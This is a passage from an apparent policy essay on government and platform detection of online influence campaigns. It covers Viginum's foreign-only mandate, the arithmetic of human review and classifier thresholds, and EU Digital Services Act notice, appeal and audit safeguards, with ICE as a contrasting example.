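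The law limits Viginum to foreign operations, but analysts usually find a campaign before they know who is behind it. Viginum's software therefore has to collect posts by French citizens to find foreign accounts among them, and the limit mostly governs what the agency does next. About a third of the inauthentic phenomena that Viginum reported fell outside the limit because they did not meet the full test for foreign interference. If Snoop's account of the Romanian election is right, the party-funded influencer campaign there would have fallen outside such a limit too. An election authority with its own powers could handle cases like that without giving an intelligence or security body a reason to study domestic politics.

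**Human review.** In the earlier example of a million accounts, the software flagged 10,890, of which 900 belonged to an operation. In 200 hours, at five minutes an account, reviewers could examine 2,400 of the flagged accounts. If they took them in random order, they would see about 198 of the 900. Ranking the flagged accounts by strength of evidence would help, unless the operators were good at making their accounts look ordinary.

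Human review also can't correct a bad instruction. ICE uses human contractors, but a careful reviewer assigned to find negative references to the agency will still identify them accurately.

A monitor can use control accounts to set how suspicious an account must look before the software flags it. Suppose that, in the same example, a stricter setting cuts the false positive rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent but reduces recall from 90 to 60 per cent. The number of genuine users flagged falls from 9,990 to 999, but the software misses another 300 operation accounts. The stricter setting would be worthwhile if flagged accounts are suspended, but perhaps not if an analyst only takes a quick look at them.

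Publishing only precision encourages companies to use cautious classifiers, whether or not caution is wise. Of the two invented classifiers with the same F1 score, the cautious one had higher precision but missed more of the relevant posts, so a company that wanted to publish a good figure would choose it. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. They have considerable freedom in how they measure these, so a reader can't easily compare two companies.

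**Notice and appeal.** When a platform in the EU removes a post or suspends an account, it generally has to give the user its reasons and say whether software made the decision. The user can complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Someone running an influence campaign already knows from a suspension that the account was found, so the main added risk of giving reasons is revealing how. Platforms can limit this risk by naming the rule the user broke without describing the signal that exposed the account.

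These rights apply only when a platform restricts something. The engineer would receive no individual notice if a government's software only labelled and stored her post. EFF found that even subpoenas for users' names usually become public only when a notified user goes to court or a company reports them. Reddit appears to be the only company that publishes separate figures for demands from DHS. An agency could notify people after it closes a case, which would avoid alerting them during the investigation.

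The largest platforms must pay for a yearly **independent audit** of how they comply with the Digital Services Act. The rules require auditors to be independent, but each platform chooses its own, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending the platform. Audits take money and staff time, but because auditors can work on closed cases under a duty of secrecy, they should let hardly any influence operation escape detection. An audit is also the only safeguard in the table that would let an outsider read ICE's dossiers and count how many describe a threat.
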